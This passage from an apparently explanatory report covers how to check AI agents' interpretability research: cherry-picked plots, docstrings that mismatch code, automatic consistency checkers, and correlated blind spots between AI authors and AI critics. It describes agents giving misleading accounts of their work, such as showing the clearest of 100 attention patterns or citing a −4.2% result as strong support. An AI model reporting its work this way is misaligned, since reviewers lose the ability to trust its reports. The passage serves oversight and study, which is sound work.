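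Even a real pattern may need no separate explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found ripples in the similarities between Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations of different character counts. They showed that such ripples arise when many values, each similar only to its neighbours, are represented in a few dimensions. An agent that saw the ripples might wrongly report that the model also uses a second, periodic code for the count.

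An agent that shows only the clearest of 100 attention patterns makes an attention head look more consistent than it is. Reviewers can ask for ten random examples next to the chosen one, and for the number of plots the agent tried.

### Code and docstrings

A docstring is a short description at the top of a function. Reviewers in a hurry may read it instead of the code, and the two can differ:

```
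def ablate_head(acts, head):
    """Replace the head's output with its average."""
    acts[:, :, head] = 0
    return acts
```

This function sets the head's output to zero, which can do much more damage than using the average. It runs without an error and gives the same result every time, but a test on an input where the average is 5 would expose the mistake, because the function would return 0.

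Most machine-written descriptions are better than this. In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), an automatic classifier judged about 15% of human-written comments inconsistent with their code, and at most 4% of those written by language models. At a 4% rate, 1,000 functions would still include 40 with inconsistent comments. The models in that study described finished code, whereas an agent may write a docstring first and then change the code without updating the docstring.

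An accurate plain-language description of what the code does would help people audit it. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined 203 bugs in code by Claude Opus and judged that people could recognise 169 of them from such a description. Many were subtle, such as dropping records that the user wanted to keep or returning a default value instead of reporting an error. But the description has to match the code's actual behaviour, not what the agent meant it to do.

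A poor description can be worse than none. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, comments did not improve programmers' judgements overall. Programmers were less accurate with inaccurate or incomplete comments than with good ones, but these poor comments still raised their average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment.

Automatic checks help only partly. *METAMON* (2025) compares documentation with a program's behaviour in tests. Of the mismatches it reported, 72% were real, but it found only 48% of all mismatches. *DocPrism* (2025) warns that a language model asked to list every inconsistency may flag over 90% of cases, too many for people to read. The limits of these checks are another reason to give agents tested functions for the standard interventions.

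### How much of the checking can people delegate?

Bai and colleagues argue that automated evaluation "raises the floor". They think agents should check that code runs, outputs match claims and results replicate, because human reviewers often skip these steps when short of time. They think people should judge whether the work is new, important and well framed.

The main reason for caution about AI checkers is that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports. People may also rely more on AI checkers as the remaining errors become harder to see. The model that wrote an artifact and the model that checked it could then miss the same error, with no person reviewing the work.

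In Bai and colleagues' study, people found 87 issues and MechEvalAgent found 118, with 67 in common. If all of these were real, and people and the agent missed issues independently of each other, there would be about 87 × 118 ÷ 67 = 153 issues in total. Together they found 138, so about 15 would remain. If both tend to overlook the same issues, more would remain, and we can't tell how many from these counts.

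The two views are compatible if people delegate the checks that produce evidence they can verify. When a critic reruns an analysis and gets 0.72 instead of 0.66, a person can confirm the difference even if the critic has blind spots. A critic's opinion about whether an experiment tests the right hypothesis is much harder to confirm, so people's time is best spent on that question. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help an expert notice that something is wrong, which would be a good standard for critics' reports too.

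Teams can also measure their checkers by planting errors, as Queen and colleagues did. If a team hides 20 known errors among its artifacts and the checkers find 15, it can use 75% as a rough value of s in the sampling calculation. Invented errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make, so the best errors to plant are copies of past failures, such as the IOI report in which an agent cited a result of −4.2% as strong support.
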